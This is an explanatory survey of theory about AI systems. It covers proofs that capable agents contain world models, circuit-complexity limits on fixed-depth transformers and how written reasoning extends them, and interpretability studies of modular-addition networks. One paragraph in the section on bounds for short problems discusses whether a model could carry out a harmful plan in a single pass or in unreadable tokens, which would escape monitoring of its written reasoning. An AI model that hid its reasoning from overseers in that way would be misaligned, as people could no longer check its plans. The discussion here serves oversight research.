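Theorists have tried to prove that capable agents must have a model of their world, and that transformers with a fixed number of layers must fail at some tasks. Such proofs would apply to every system of the given kind, unlike a proof about the accuracy of one trained network.

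### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have, in one sense, an internal model of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no such model, because an agent can keep looking at the world itself.

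The environment has a finite number of states. At each step the agent sees the current state and takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. These probabilities stay the same over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A *world model* is a set of estimates of all these probabilities, with a limit on the error.

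Richens and colleagues define an agent by its *policy*, the function that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a set of sequences, any of which counts as success. The *goal depth* n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. An agent has a *failure rate* of d if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − d times the best achievable chance. With d = 0.5, for example, it succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent. The definition places no conditions on how the agent works or how it learned.

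To see how choices between goals reveal a probability, imagine a robot and a sticky door that opens with probability P when the robot pushes it. The robot gets an either-or goal:

- press a red button, then push the door 25 times and have it open at most k times; or
- press a blue button, then push the door 25 times and have it open more than k times.

The first action shows which option the robot is pursuing. If the door opens about half the time, blue is a much better choice when k is 3, and red is much better when k is 22. As k rises from 0 to 25, a perfect agent switches from blue to red at the value of k where the two options are about equally likely to succeed, which is close to 25P. Dividing that value by 25 gives an estimate of P. For P = 0.5, the switch comes at 12 or 13, so the estimate is 0.48 or 0.52. By repeating this for every state, action and result, an experimenter can recover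 the whole world model from first actions alone.

The button press is one sub-goal, and each push adds two: pushing the door and getting the required result. So the goal has depth 51.

An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. With d = 0.5, it can take the worse option whenever that option's chance of success is at least half the other's. In this example, the switch could then come anywhere from 11 to 14, which gives estimates from 0.44 to 0.56. Richens and colleagues proved a general limit on the error of the estimate P̂:

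|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) )

For P = 0.5 and n = 51, this is √(0.5/50) = 0.10 when d = 0, and √(0.5/25), or about 0.14, when d = 0.5. The errors in the door example are smaller than these because the formula has to hold for every P, n and d. Greater depth reduces the error even for a mediocre agent. If d stays at 0.5 but the agent can handle goals of depth 10,001, its choices determine P to within 0.01.

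The limit is much less informative about rare events. If the door opens 1% of the time, the possible error at n = 51 and d = 0 is about 0.02, twice the probability of the door opening. A perfect robot would press red even for k = 0, because there is a 78% chance that all 25 pushes fail. It would make the same choices if the door never opened. Richens and colleagues note that an agent with limited depth may not have to learn about some unlikely transitions, which could matter if one of them is an accident.

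They also tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random movement through it, using longer records to produce more capable agents, then recovered a model from each agent's choices. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so d was 1 and the theorem's limit was useless. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the depth the agents could handle with an average failure rate of 4%. So the method can work when agents break the theorem's conditions, at least in an environment this small.

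A second theorem shows that agents need no such model if they only pursue goals they can achieve in the next step. To open the door at once, a robot only has to take the action most likely to open it. It would push if pushing works 90% of the time and knocking 30%, and it would also push if pushing works 60% of the time and knocking 10%. Richens and colleagues proved that no procedure can extract even a rough estimate of the probabilities from the policy of a perfect one-step agent.

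### Encoding a model and using it

The main theorem supports the claim that the policy of any sufficiently capable agent encodes a world model. Richens and colleagues say the theorem does not show how the agent uses the model, for example whether it plans with it.

A lookup table that listed the best action for every goal and every history would be impossibly large, but it would meet the definition of a perfect agent, so an experimenter could recover a world model from it. The table itself would only pair goals and histories with actions, without making any predictions. The experimenter would turn those pairs into probabilities.

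Richens and colleagues add that a capable agent's activations must encode a world model too, because the policy is a function of the activations. That is true of the activations across all goals. For any one goal, they only have to determine whether the agent presses red or blue, which is one bit. The estimate of P comes from combining the choices for many values of k. A real network is far too small to store the full table, so it probably reuses some information about the door from one goal to the next. But that argument depends on the network's size, which is not part of the theorem.

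The recovered model can also differ from what the agent has learned. An agent that has an accurate model but plans badly may fail the competence condition, and the procedure is then not guaranteed to work. The theorem also doesn't require the agent to know what causes what. If two variables change in the same time step, a perfect agent can predict them jointly without knowing which one affects the other. Earlier work by Richens and Tom Everitt showed that adapting to a changed environment can require that causal knowledge.

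The original proof assumes that the agent never randomises and always sees the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that randomise, the new proof needs a failure rate below one half. Otherwise an agent could always toss a coin between red and blue and still succeed at least half as often as the best agent, and its choices would reveal nothing about P. Cifuentes also showed that the proof works with simpler goals, such as a choice between a run of one outcome and a run of its opposite.

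The extension to hidden states is surprising because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This works because the goals still refer to the true states and have no time limit. The robot's only informed choice is the first one, between red and blue. After pressing the button, it can act at random, since it will eventually end up at the door and push it the required number of times, though it may never find out whether it succeeded. The result would fail if the goals referred to what the agent observes, and Cifuentes suspects that it could also fail if there were a penalty for taking too long.

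The theorem is particularly weak evidence of planning because an agent can perform perfectly on the goals in the proof by making one well-informed choice and then acting randomly.

### The good regulator theorem

An older paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970), is often cited for a similar conclusion. Conant and Ashby studied regulators, which respond to a system in order to control an outcome, as a thermostat does. They called a regulator optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, as measured by entropy. They concluded that a brain, so far as it is successful and efficient at keeping its owner alive, must learn by forming models of its environment.

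The proof starts with a regulator that sometimes responds to the same state of the system with two actions that lead to different outcomes. This regulator is not optimal, because shifting probability from one action to the other would make the outcomes more predictable. In an optimal regulator, therefore, all the actions used in a given state lead to the same outcome, so we can delete all but one without loss. The regulator is then a function from states to actions, and Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

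Conant and Ashby's theorem applies only to the simplest good regulators. Suppose a house has two identical heaters, and a thermostat picks one at random whenever the house is cold. Its action is not a function of the temperature, so it isn't a model in the theorem's sense, but it controls the temperature as well as a thermostat that always uses the same heater. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that such regulators exist and call them unnecessarily complex. Their title leaves out the restriction to the simplest regulators, and so do people who cite the theorem as proof that any successful controller has a model.

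The word "model" also means very little here. Richens and colleagues object that the function can be constant. If leaving a vent open keeps a room at the right temperature in all weather, a device that always leaves it open counts as a model of the weather. For a similar reason, they do not treat a policy as evidence of a world model just because it always responds to a given state in the same way. Their own theorem requires much more, since the policy must determine numerical predictions.

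Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version that covers every good regulator. They treat an agent and its environment as two coupled machines and pick a set of acceptable joint states, such as those where the agent's temperature is safe. The agent is a good regulator if the pair can start in some state and stay in that set forever. An observer can then interpret each of the agent's internal states as a belief about which states the environment might be in, and these beliefs change consistently with what the agent senses.

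The theorem needs very few assumptions because the beliefs can be trivial, such as the belief that the environment could be in any state. This is how Virgo and colleagues account for the simple robots and simulated creatures that do tasks with no apparent model. They also say that the beliefs depend on the observer's choices, so two observers can attribute different beliefs to the same agent. The condition is necessary, but finding that an agent meets it therefore tells us very little about how the agent works inside.

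### How much information one optimal policy carries

In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculated how much information success requires for an agent whose only objective is to collect as much reward as possible over time. The reward depends on the current state. The agent sees the full state and always takes the same action in the same state. If the environment has s states and m actions, learning which policy is optimal gives an observer exactly s log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

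The observer doesn't know the transition probabilities and treats all possible environments as equally likely. There are m^s policies, because the agent picks one of m actions in each of s states. If policy A is best in some environment, then swapping the effects of A's and B's actions in every state where they differ makes policy B best, because B now produces exactly the behaviour that A produced before. Each policy is therefore best in an equal share of the environments, and ties are so rare that they don't affect the result. Learning which policy is best leaves 1/m^s of the possibilities, which amounts to s log₂ m bits of information.

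For an environment the size of Richens and colleagues' example, with 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment has 1,900 independent probabilities. An agent can therefore be perfect at one objective while its policy carries only a tiny part of the information in a complete world model. Richens and colleagues extract much more information from a policy because their agent has to respond well to many goals, and its response to each one provides new information about the environment.

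The result assumes that the reward varies across states, that the observer initially treats the actions symmetrically, and that the agent is exactly optimal. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form this information takes inside an agent. A plain list of 20 actions already carries all 46 bits for an observer who knows the list is optimal.

### Does capable behaviour require agent-like structure?

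Many alignment researchers want a stronger theorem, one about the parts inside an agent. According to John Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), it would have to show that if a system robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states, then the system very probably contains a world model and a search process as distinct parts. The search process would take in a problem and return a plan, and it would interact with the rest of the system only through that input and output.

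Wentworth gives "zero credit" to results that establish only equivalent behaviour, including the good regulator theorem. Richens and colleagues' theorem would presumably get no credit either, because it recovers a model from the policy and assumes an environment with no hidden state.

In the discussion below the post, Alex Flint, another alignment researcher, described an agent that reaches good plans without ever storing an overall world model. It starts with some plan and then repeats three steps:

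1. Sample a number of candidate world models.
2. Score each one by how well it fits the data.
3. Adjust the plan slightly to do better in each candidate world, giving more weight to the candidates with higher scores.

Over time the plan should converge on the one an ordinary agent would reach by first working out its beliefs and then planning. But the computer's memory never contains those beliefs as a whole, and someone reading the program might struggle to separate the modelling from the planning. The agent still evaluates candidate models, so the example counts more against the need for a distinct, stored model than against the need for modelling of any kind.

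Flint's agent generally needs more computation, and he suggested trying to prove that the most efficient version would keep the two parts separate. Even with such a proof, one would need evidence that training favours efficient agents, as in the debate over minimal circuits.

Others proposed counterexamples to the premise. A virus can make people cough across a whole continent without any world model. One reply was that this steering isn't robust, since a virus that doesn't evolve cannot respond when people become immune. But if it does evolve, one has to decide whether natural selection counts as having a world model and a way to plan. Much of the difficulty is in stating the theorem. Alex Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, asks under what conditions agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure, and whether anything that occurs naturally meets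 those conditions.

### What a transformer cannot compute in one pass

Proofs about computation concern the resources needed to solve a task. A transformer with a fixed number of layers does a fixed number of rounds of arithmetic for each token, however long the input is. Some tasks seem to need more rounds as the input grows, because each step depends on the one before. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what theorists have proved about these limits.

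The proofs translate transformers into circuits of logic gates by building a small circuit for each operation in a layer and joining these circuits together. The number of layers is fixed, so the depth of the whole circuit, which is the length of its longest path, is fixed too. The relevant circuits fall into two classes, *AC⁰* and *TC⁰*. Circuits in both classes have a fixed depth, and their number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input length n. *AC⁰* circuits use NOT gates, as well as AND and OR gates that can take any number of inputs. *TC⁰* circuits can also use majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.

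Which class applies depends on numerical precision, the number of bits the transformer uses to store each value. If the precision stays fixed as inputs get longer, the transformer can compute only what AC⁰ circuits can. If it grows like log n, where n is the number of input tokens, the limit is TC⁰, because attention can then average over all n tokens and TC⁰'s majority gates can compute such averages. That growth means about 10 bits for a thousand tokens and 20 for a million. Unlimited precision would make transformers more powerful, but most theorists consider it unrealistic.

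The limit for fixed precision leads to an unconditional result, because mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC⁰ circuits cannot decide whether most of the digits in a string are ones. A fixed-precision transformer that answers in one pass must therefore get some long string wrong.

With log n precision, the most interesting limits rely on unproved conjectures. One example involves the shell game from Li, Guo and Andreas's experiments, in which a model follows a series of shuffles. A theorem by David Barrington implies that, with five objects, this task is as hard as any in the class NC¹, which most theorists believe is larger than TC⁰. If they are right, no fixed transformer of this type can follow series of shuffles of every length in one pass. But Kolaitis and Sengupta, writing in August 2026, note that nobody had proved even that TC⁰ is smaller than PTIME, the class of problems a computer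 can solve in polynomial time, which includes NC¹.

These are also worst-case results. A transformer fails at a task in this sense if it gets even one input wrong. If 90% of the digits in a string are ones, a modest sample will almost always reveal the majority, and the hard cases are strings with nearly equal numbers of ones and zeros. A model could therefore be consistent with every theorem and still be right on practically every string anyone gives it.

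### How writing down steps extends the limit

A language model can get around the limit on rounds by writing. Each token it produces goes back in as input, so the result of one pass is available to the next. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect results on how much this helps:

| Intermediate tokens | Precision | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Fixed | At most AC⁰ |
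| None, or about log n | About log n bits | At most TC⁰ |
| About n | About log n bits | At most what a Turing machine can do in about n² steps |
| Any polynomial in n | About log n bits | Exactly the problems in PTIME |
| No limit | About log n bits | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape. The rows for about n tokens and for polynomially many tokens assume a simplified form of attention that averages over the highest-scoring tokens and ignores the rest.

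Theorists show that written steps are enough by constructing a transformer that imitates a Turing machine. Each token records what the machine wrote and which way it moved in one step. The transformer has no tape, so it finds the current symbol by adding up all the past moves to get the machine's position, then looking up what the machine last wrote there.

This is slow, because a Turing machine has to move along its tape to reach anything stored far away. An ordinary computer can look up any item directly, so a textbook algorithm that takes t steps on one may take around t² steps on a Turing machine. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) gives much shorter simulations. For a million-step algorithm with 20-bit numbers, ignoring constant factors, the older method could need a trillion tokens. The new one needs about 400 million,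 or 20 million if the algorithm uses no multiplication or division. The paper also proves that no method that writes ordinary tokens can improve on the 20 million figure, because writing out a 20-bit number takes on the order of 20 tokens.

The constructions also require changes to a standard transformer. In one, the network gets wider as inputs get longer. In another, it passes on vectors instead of text, and in a third, it has an extra recurrent layer that carries a running state from token to token. It remains open whether a trained model that writes out its reasoning follows a textbook algorithm.

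### Why a bound for all lengths says little about one short problem

The limits on a single pass apply as inputs grow without end. They imply that a given network fails once inputs are long enough, but they usually don't specify that length, which can be enormous.

The shell game is an example. Li, Guo and Andreas found signs of the associative algorithm, which doubles the number of shuffles a network can combine with each layer. Three layers can handle 8 shuffles, and seven can handle 128. A network that uses this algorithm fails on long enough series, as the conjecture requires. But with 18 layers it could combine about 262,000 shuffles, roughly the number of tokens in the 256,000-token context window that Kolaitis and Sengupta give as a realistic example. With 40 layers, it could combine about a trillion.

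Suppose a model follows five shuffles, writing out each arrangement, and then gives the right answer. Three layers are enough for five shuffles, so we can't conclude from the theory that the model needed to write the arrangements out. It may have worked out the answer before it wrote anything. Ye and colleagues' result on connected graphs is more useful for a particular network, since it gives a definite limit for each number of layers.

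The same problem affects a common safety argument, that a model cannot carry out a complicated harmful plan without reasoning about it in text that people can read. If the conjecture about TC⁰ is true, a model does have to pass intermediate results through its written tokens when the chain of dependent steps is long enough. But a given harmful plan may be short enough for a single pass. The theorems also don't require the tokens to be readable. In the Turing machine construction, the tokens form a log of moves, and a different code for the same moves would work equally well. Developers therefore have to measure how much a particular model relies on its written reasoning, and check separately whether a reader can follow it.

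## Small networks taken apart completely: modular addition

A theorem about every possible solver can't show which method one trained network uses. Some researchers therefore study networks so small that they can examine every weight and run every possible input. Their usual task is *modular addition*, in which the network receives two whole numbers from 0 to n − 1 and must give the remainder after dividing their sum by n. With n = 12 this is the arithmetic of a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. Even with n = 113 there are only 12,769 possible inputs.

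The first group to explain such a network in detail thought they had fully worked out its algorithm. Other researchers have since revised the explanation several times. The networks get practically every answer right, so the explanations differ only in how they describe the computation inside.

### Adding angles on a circle

Two numbers can be added modulo 12 by placing the numbers 0 to 11 around a circle, 30° apart, and adding their angles. For example, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°, which add up to 420°. A full turn leads back to the same point, so 420° is the same position as 60°, which is where 2 is. The method also works if neighbouring numbers are k times as far apart, where k is called the *frequency*. With k = 5 the steps are 150°, so 8 is at 120° and 6 is at 180°, and their sum, 300°, is the position of 2.

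A network can represent a point on the circle by its two coordinates, a cosine and a sine. Let w be the angle between neighbouring numbers, which is 360° × k/n. The coordinates of the sum follow from those of the inputs a and b:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The network then gives each possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

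This equals 1 when c is the right answer, and is less than 1 for every other c as long as k and n have no common factor. The network outputs the answer with the highest score.

### The Clock account

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, concluded that a trained transformer does this. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs for n = 113. It memorised those pairs first, and started to get new pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs. According to their analysis, the final network adds angles at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and sums the five scores. At any single frequency, the nearest wrong answer scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. But the nearest wrong answer is different at each frequency, so the sum separates the right answer from the wrong ones more clearly.

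They had several kinds of evidence. The network first turns each number into a vector, called its *embedding*. These vectors contained only six frequencies of substantial size, and the later layers used five of them. After the attention layer comes an *MLP* layer, an ordinary layer of weights and ReLU units called *neurons*. The weights that turn the neurons' activations into scores consisted almost entirely of cosines and sines at those five frequencies. The quantities those weights picked up were close to cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), which accounted for 93% to 98% of their variation.

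The researchers also ran ablations on the scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the network much worse, while removing everything except those five cut its loss, the measure of error used in training, by 70%. They wrote that they had managed to "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) also called it "a completely understandable algorithm".

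This evidence is strongest for the circles at the input and cos(w(a+b)) at the output, and weaker for the steps between them. The textbook formula multiplies cosines and sines to get from one to the other, and Nanda and colleagues attributed that step to the attention and MLP layers together. They found that most neurons' activations were close to products of cosines and sines, but they did not work out how the network produced those products. The ablations don't settle this either, because any mechanism that ends with cos(w(a+b)) would respond to them in the same way.

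### The Pizza algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found another way that networks can do the middle part of the computation. They named the method above *Clock* and located its multiplication in the attention layer. They then trained networks for n = 59 with constant attention, which can only add the two input vectors with fixed weights. These networks still placed the numbers on circles and learned the task.

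The alternative, *Pizza*, starts by averaging the two vectors. The result is the midpoint between two points on the circle:

cos(w(a−b)/2) × ( cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2) )

The midpoint lies in a direction that depends on a + b, but at half the required angle, and it flips to the opposite side of the centre when the first factor is negative. Absolute values solve both problems. They ignore the flip, and |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t, which doubles the angle. Absolute values are also easy for an MLP layer, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The score for each answer is then approximately

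|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The second factor is the whole of Clock's score. The first depends on how far apart the inputs are. For n = 12 and k = 1, it makes the following difference:

| Sum | Right answer | Clock: right answer | Clock: best wrong answer | Pizza: right answer | Pizza: best wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 + 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 8 + 2 | 10 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |

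For 8 + 6, the inputs are 2 apart, so the Pizza factor is cos 30° = 0.87 and the right answer still scores highest. But 8 and 2 are opposite each other on a clock face. Their midpoint is the centre of the circle, as is the midpoint of 9 and 3, so the factor is cos 90° = 0 and all twelve answers tie. Pizza therefore needs a second frequency to compute 8 + 2, while Clock needs only one.

An ordinary Pizza score at k = 2 would not be enough. The factor for 8 + 2 would be 1, but the steps would be 60°, which puts 4 and 10 at the same point. Zhong and colleagues found that their networks had a neater solution. They had a second circle at twice the frequency, where the midpoint is already at the full angle w(a+b) and needs no doubling. The network compares that midpoint with the answers on the original circle and reverses the sign, which gives

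−cos(w(a−b)) × cos(w(a+b−c))

For 8 + 2 the first factor is −cos 180° = 1, so 10 scores 1 and 4 scores −1. For 8 + 6 it is −cos 60° = −0.5, which lowers the right answer's score, so the second circle must have less weight than the first. If it has half the weight, the right answer scores highest in both cases, with a combined score of 0.62 for 8 + 6 and 0.5 for 8 + 2.

Two observations ruled out Clock for the constant-attention network. First, nudging the vector for a changed the scores in almost the same way as nudging the vector for b, with a similarity of 99%, where 100% means identical. One would expect this if the network uses only the sum of the two vectors, and Clock doesn't generally have this symmetry. The similarity was 33% in a network with ordinary attention. Second, the score of the right answer depended strongly on the distance between a and b. When the researchers kept only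 one circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in scores and the Clock formula explained 75%. Accuracy fell to 33% overall and to zero at particular distances between a and b.

Zhong and colleagues still accepted that networks with ordinary attention use Clock. Their result counted against the idea that this task leads networks to one familiar algorithm. When they mixed constant and learned attention, networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as the share of learned attention rose, and wider networks switched later. The selection premise, that training produces a particular mechanism, would therefore have to specify the architecture as well as the task. The two algorithms together accounted for only a minority of networks. Of the one-layer networks that reached perfect validation accuracy, 34% met the criterion for circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of deeper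 ones. Zhong and colleagues left most of the others unexplained.

### The MLP layer as numerical integration

Neither group had explained how the MLP layer works. They had run it on every input and checked that its outputs fitted a formula. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, found the missing step for constant-attention networks. Each neuron mostly uses a single frequency and has a *phase* φ, an angle that sets where its wave peaks. The phase of its output weights is almost exactly twice the phase of its input. Leaving aside the Pizza factor, a neuron adds this amount to the score of answer c:

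ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ)

The phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons is like estimating the area under a curve with narrow rectangles. The exact area is

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c))

with φ going once around the circle. In the network they studied most closely, the neurons' sum differed from this integral by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. They also trained 150 others. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, and in most of the rest only a few neurons did not.

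They then found that the Clock formula fitted the scores of these supposed Pizza networks better than the Pizza formula did, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86 (1 would be a perfect fit). This happened because most neurons also had a weaker second frequency, usually twice the main one. It adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a−b))cos(w(a+b−c)), the same correction as the extra circle above, and so corrects the scores in cases where Pizza fails. Zhong and colleagues had considered those extra circles largely unimportant to the final predictions. Their test on isolated circles had removed the correction, which is probably why the Pizza formula fitted so well there. A network that averages its inputs can therefore produce scores that look like Clock's, so the formula that best fits the output doesn't identify the mechanism.

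He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, gave a similar account of networks without attention. They describe the neurons as taking a majority vote, in which each neuron's signal is noisy but most of the noise cancels. They proved that some noise remains in an idealised network that squares its neurons' inputs instead of applying ReLU. For inputs x and y, this network's output has false peaks at 2x and 2y, each half as high as the true one. With n = 23, the sum 8 + 6 would have its main peak at 14 and smaller ones at 16 and 12.

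They also tested which part of ReLU matters by replacing it after training. The network was still right every time with |x| or x², but accuracy dropped to about 4%, roughly chance, with x or x³. The vote therefore depends on the part of ReLU that treats positive and negative inputs alike, as expected if the network relies on absolute values.

### One abstract algorithm for all the networks

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that the earlier explanations are all versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. That algorithm is related to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets you replace a large remainder problem with several small ones. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

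A neuron can compute something like a small remainder. If n = 66 and the frequency is 11, each step from one number to the next is 60° around the circle, so 0, 6, 12 and all other multiples of 6 land on the same point. A neuron at this frequency responds only to the remainder after dividing by 6. If n is 67, which is prime, there are no such exact groups, but 0, 6 and 12 still land close together. A neuron that responds to 0 with strength 1 responds to 6 with 0.996 and to 12 with 0.98. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an *approximate coset*. Each frequency narrows the answer to a different group, and a handful of frequencies is enough to identify it. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed for a clear margin grows only with the logarithm of n, and the number they counted in trained networks grew in about the same way.

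They tested many more networks than the earlier studies did, with one to four layers, with and without attention, and for both prime and composite n. When they replaced first-layer neurons with fitted waves, the networks generally kept their accuracy. The input to each first-layer neuron was close to a wave in a plus a wave in b, with no products. Nanda and colleagues had found products in activations after ReLU, but applying ReLU to a sum of waves creates product terms, so those products could have come from ReLU without any earlier multiplication.

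The new account unifies the earlier ones by being less specific. McCracken and colleagues say that very different Clock or Pizza circuits could carry out the same abstract algorithm. They do not know why networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding use about n/2 frequencies, while networks with either a trainable embedding or another layer use only a handful. They say the networks may be doing something everyone has missed.

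### Does any trained network use Clock?

In December 2025, much of the same team went further in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), writing that Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They looked at the inputs to all the first-layer neurons that share a frequency. If each input is a wave in a plus a wave in b, the points for all pairs (a, b) almost always form one of two shapes. They form a filled disc, as in Pizza, when the two waves have equal phases, and a torus, the surface of a ring, when the phases are independent. Clock would need a circle at this stage, because it would already have combined the two angles into one, and sums of this kind can't produce a circle.

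The most direct evidence came from the trained network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of Clock. Its first-layer inputs formed the same disc as those of the Pizza network, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of their variation. The team also trained 703 networks of each of four types for n = 59. The neurons' peaks had very similar distributions in transformers with learned attention and with constant attention, and were concentrated where a and b are close together. Only networks that received the two vectors side by side, rather than added together, tended to form a torus.

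This is strong evidence that learned attention does not turn two angles into one before the MLP layer, but "does not occur" goes a little too far. The theorem assumes that the neurons' inputs contain no products. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report in an appendix that some neurons in the learned-attention networks have a product-like term, so attention multiplies a little. They also say that the two types of transformer are very close on every measure, but in their own table they describe the difference on the 2023 nudging test as very strong.

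The finding also counts more against Clock as Zhong and colleagues defined it than against the original account, which did not assign the multiplication to attention alone. Every revision of the 2023 work has kept the circles, the small set of frequencies in transformers, and final scores that are highest at a + b. Researchers were wrong about the intermediate step, which they had inferred from a trigonometric identity that would have been sufficient for the task.

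No direct rebuttal of the December paper seems to have appeared by late 2026, but not everyone has adopted its conclusion. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) still presents Clock and Pizza as different algorithms for the same task, and cites the Chinese Remainder account as a framework that unifies them.

Researchers are also still working out why training finds these solutions. He et al. proved, for a simplified network, that frequencies compete within each neuron. The winner tends to be the frequency that starts largest and whose input and output phases already nearly match. Wang, Yao et al. wrote in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (October 2026) that the way training selects these circuits from the data "remains unclear". They proposed that the statistics of the addition table make each frequency develop almost independently of the others. If they are right, their argument about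 training would support the selection premise, at least for two-layer networks on this task.

### Proving that a network is accurate

All these accounts rest on fits and experiments. Another way to test an explanation is to use it to prove something about the network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this by proving lower bounds on accuracy for a simpler task, finding the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each bound applies to one particular trained network, unlike the bounds on what every solver needs.

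The networks had a single attention layer and no MLP. They work by attending much more to larger numbers and copying what they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so 40 gets about 41 times as much as 37. The researchers trained 151 such networks, which averaged 99.92% accuracy.

A proof consists of a procedure that calculates a number from a network's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number is no higher than the network's true accuracy. Running the procedure on a particular network then proves that the network is at least that accurate. The calculation makes up most of the proof's length, so Gross and colleagues measured length by the number of arithmetic operations.

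The simplest procedure runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs and counts the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy, but the number of inputs grows so fast that the method is infeasible for larger networks. A shorter proof must cover many inputs at once, which requires some knowledge of the weights. The "cubic" proof, named for how its length grows with the range of numbers, separates the network into three paths: where it attends, what it copies, and a direct route from the last number to the output. The researchers proved that, because of this structure, it is enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers. For the input 12, 50, 7, 30, the relevant sequences include 12, 50, 12, 30 and 7, 50, 7, 30. If the network gets all the relevant sequences right, it must also get the original right.

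Still shorter proofs also use the fact that attention depends mostly on the size of each number. The table gives averages over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Approximate operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with attention reduced to its main pattern | 4 million | 67.5% |
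| Sub-cubic, with a cruder treatment of the direct path | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The networks are the same in every row, so the decline comes from the proofs. When a proof doesn't calculate part of a network exactly, it has to use the value that would do the most damage. Gross and colleagues call this a *pessimal ablation*. An ordinary ablation might instead set that part to zero or to its average.

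Adding up the worst cases for separate parts of a network can give a total far worse than any that really occurs. Suppose one part adds y to a score and another subtracts y, where y is between 0 and 10. The total is always 0. But bounding the parts separately means allowing for 0 from the first and −10 from the second, even though these would need different values of y. Partly correcting for this kind of mismatch raised the sub-cubic bound from 34.9% to 70.2%, with about the same number of operations.

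### What a proof of accuracy leaves out

The proof of the 67.5% bound keeps the main pattern in the attention scores and limits how much damage the remainder could do. It shows that the described part is sufficient for the network to be right at least 67.5% of the time. It does not show where the other 32 percentage points come from. The discarded parts might contribute to them, or the bound might be too pessimistic. In an ablation, setting the effect of word order on attention to zero left accuracy practically unchanged, which suggests that at least one discarded part does very little.

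A proof can also succeed when the network does much more than the proof describes. A larger network might also find the smallest of the four numbers and store it where the output layer ignores it. The same proof would give the same figure for that network, because the extra computation doesn't affect the answers. The proof therefore can't support the minimality inference, that the network does nothing beyond the mechanism described. The proof's steps also needn't match the network's. The cubic proof compares an input with simpler sequences, but the network processes only the sequence it receives.

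A tight bound alone is no evidence that an explanation is faithful, meaning that its steps match the network's own, because running every input gives a perfect bound without any explanation. A tight bound with a short proof is better evidence, because a short proof can't check cases one by one and has to rely on regularities that really exist in the weights. Consistent with this, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs tended to leave fewer of the network's parameters unexplained. But they also found that the shortest proofs simplify the network in ways that don't match how it actually works, for example by discarding components that are small but not zero.

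They tested the connection by comparing networks under the same type of proof. Some proofs treat the attention scores as a single pattern, which is closer to the truth for some networks than for others. The bounds were tighter for networks where it was closer. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, R² was 0.41, so this measure of faithfulness accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in tightness. The measure is also narrow, because it compares one matrix with its approximation and doesn't check the whole sequence of steps.

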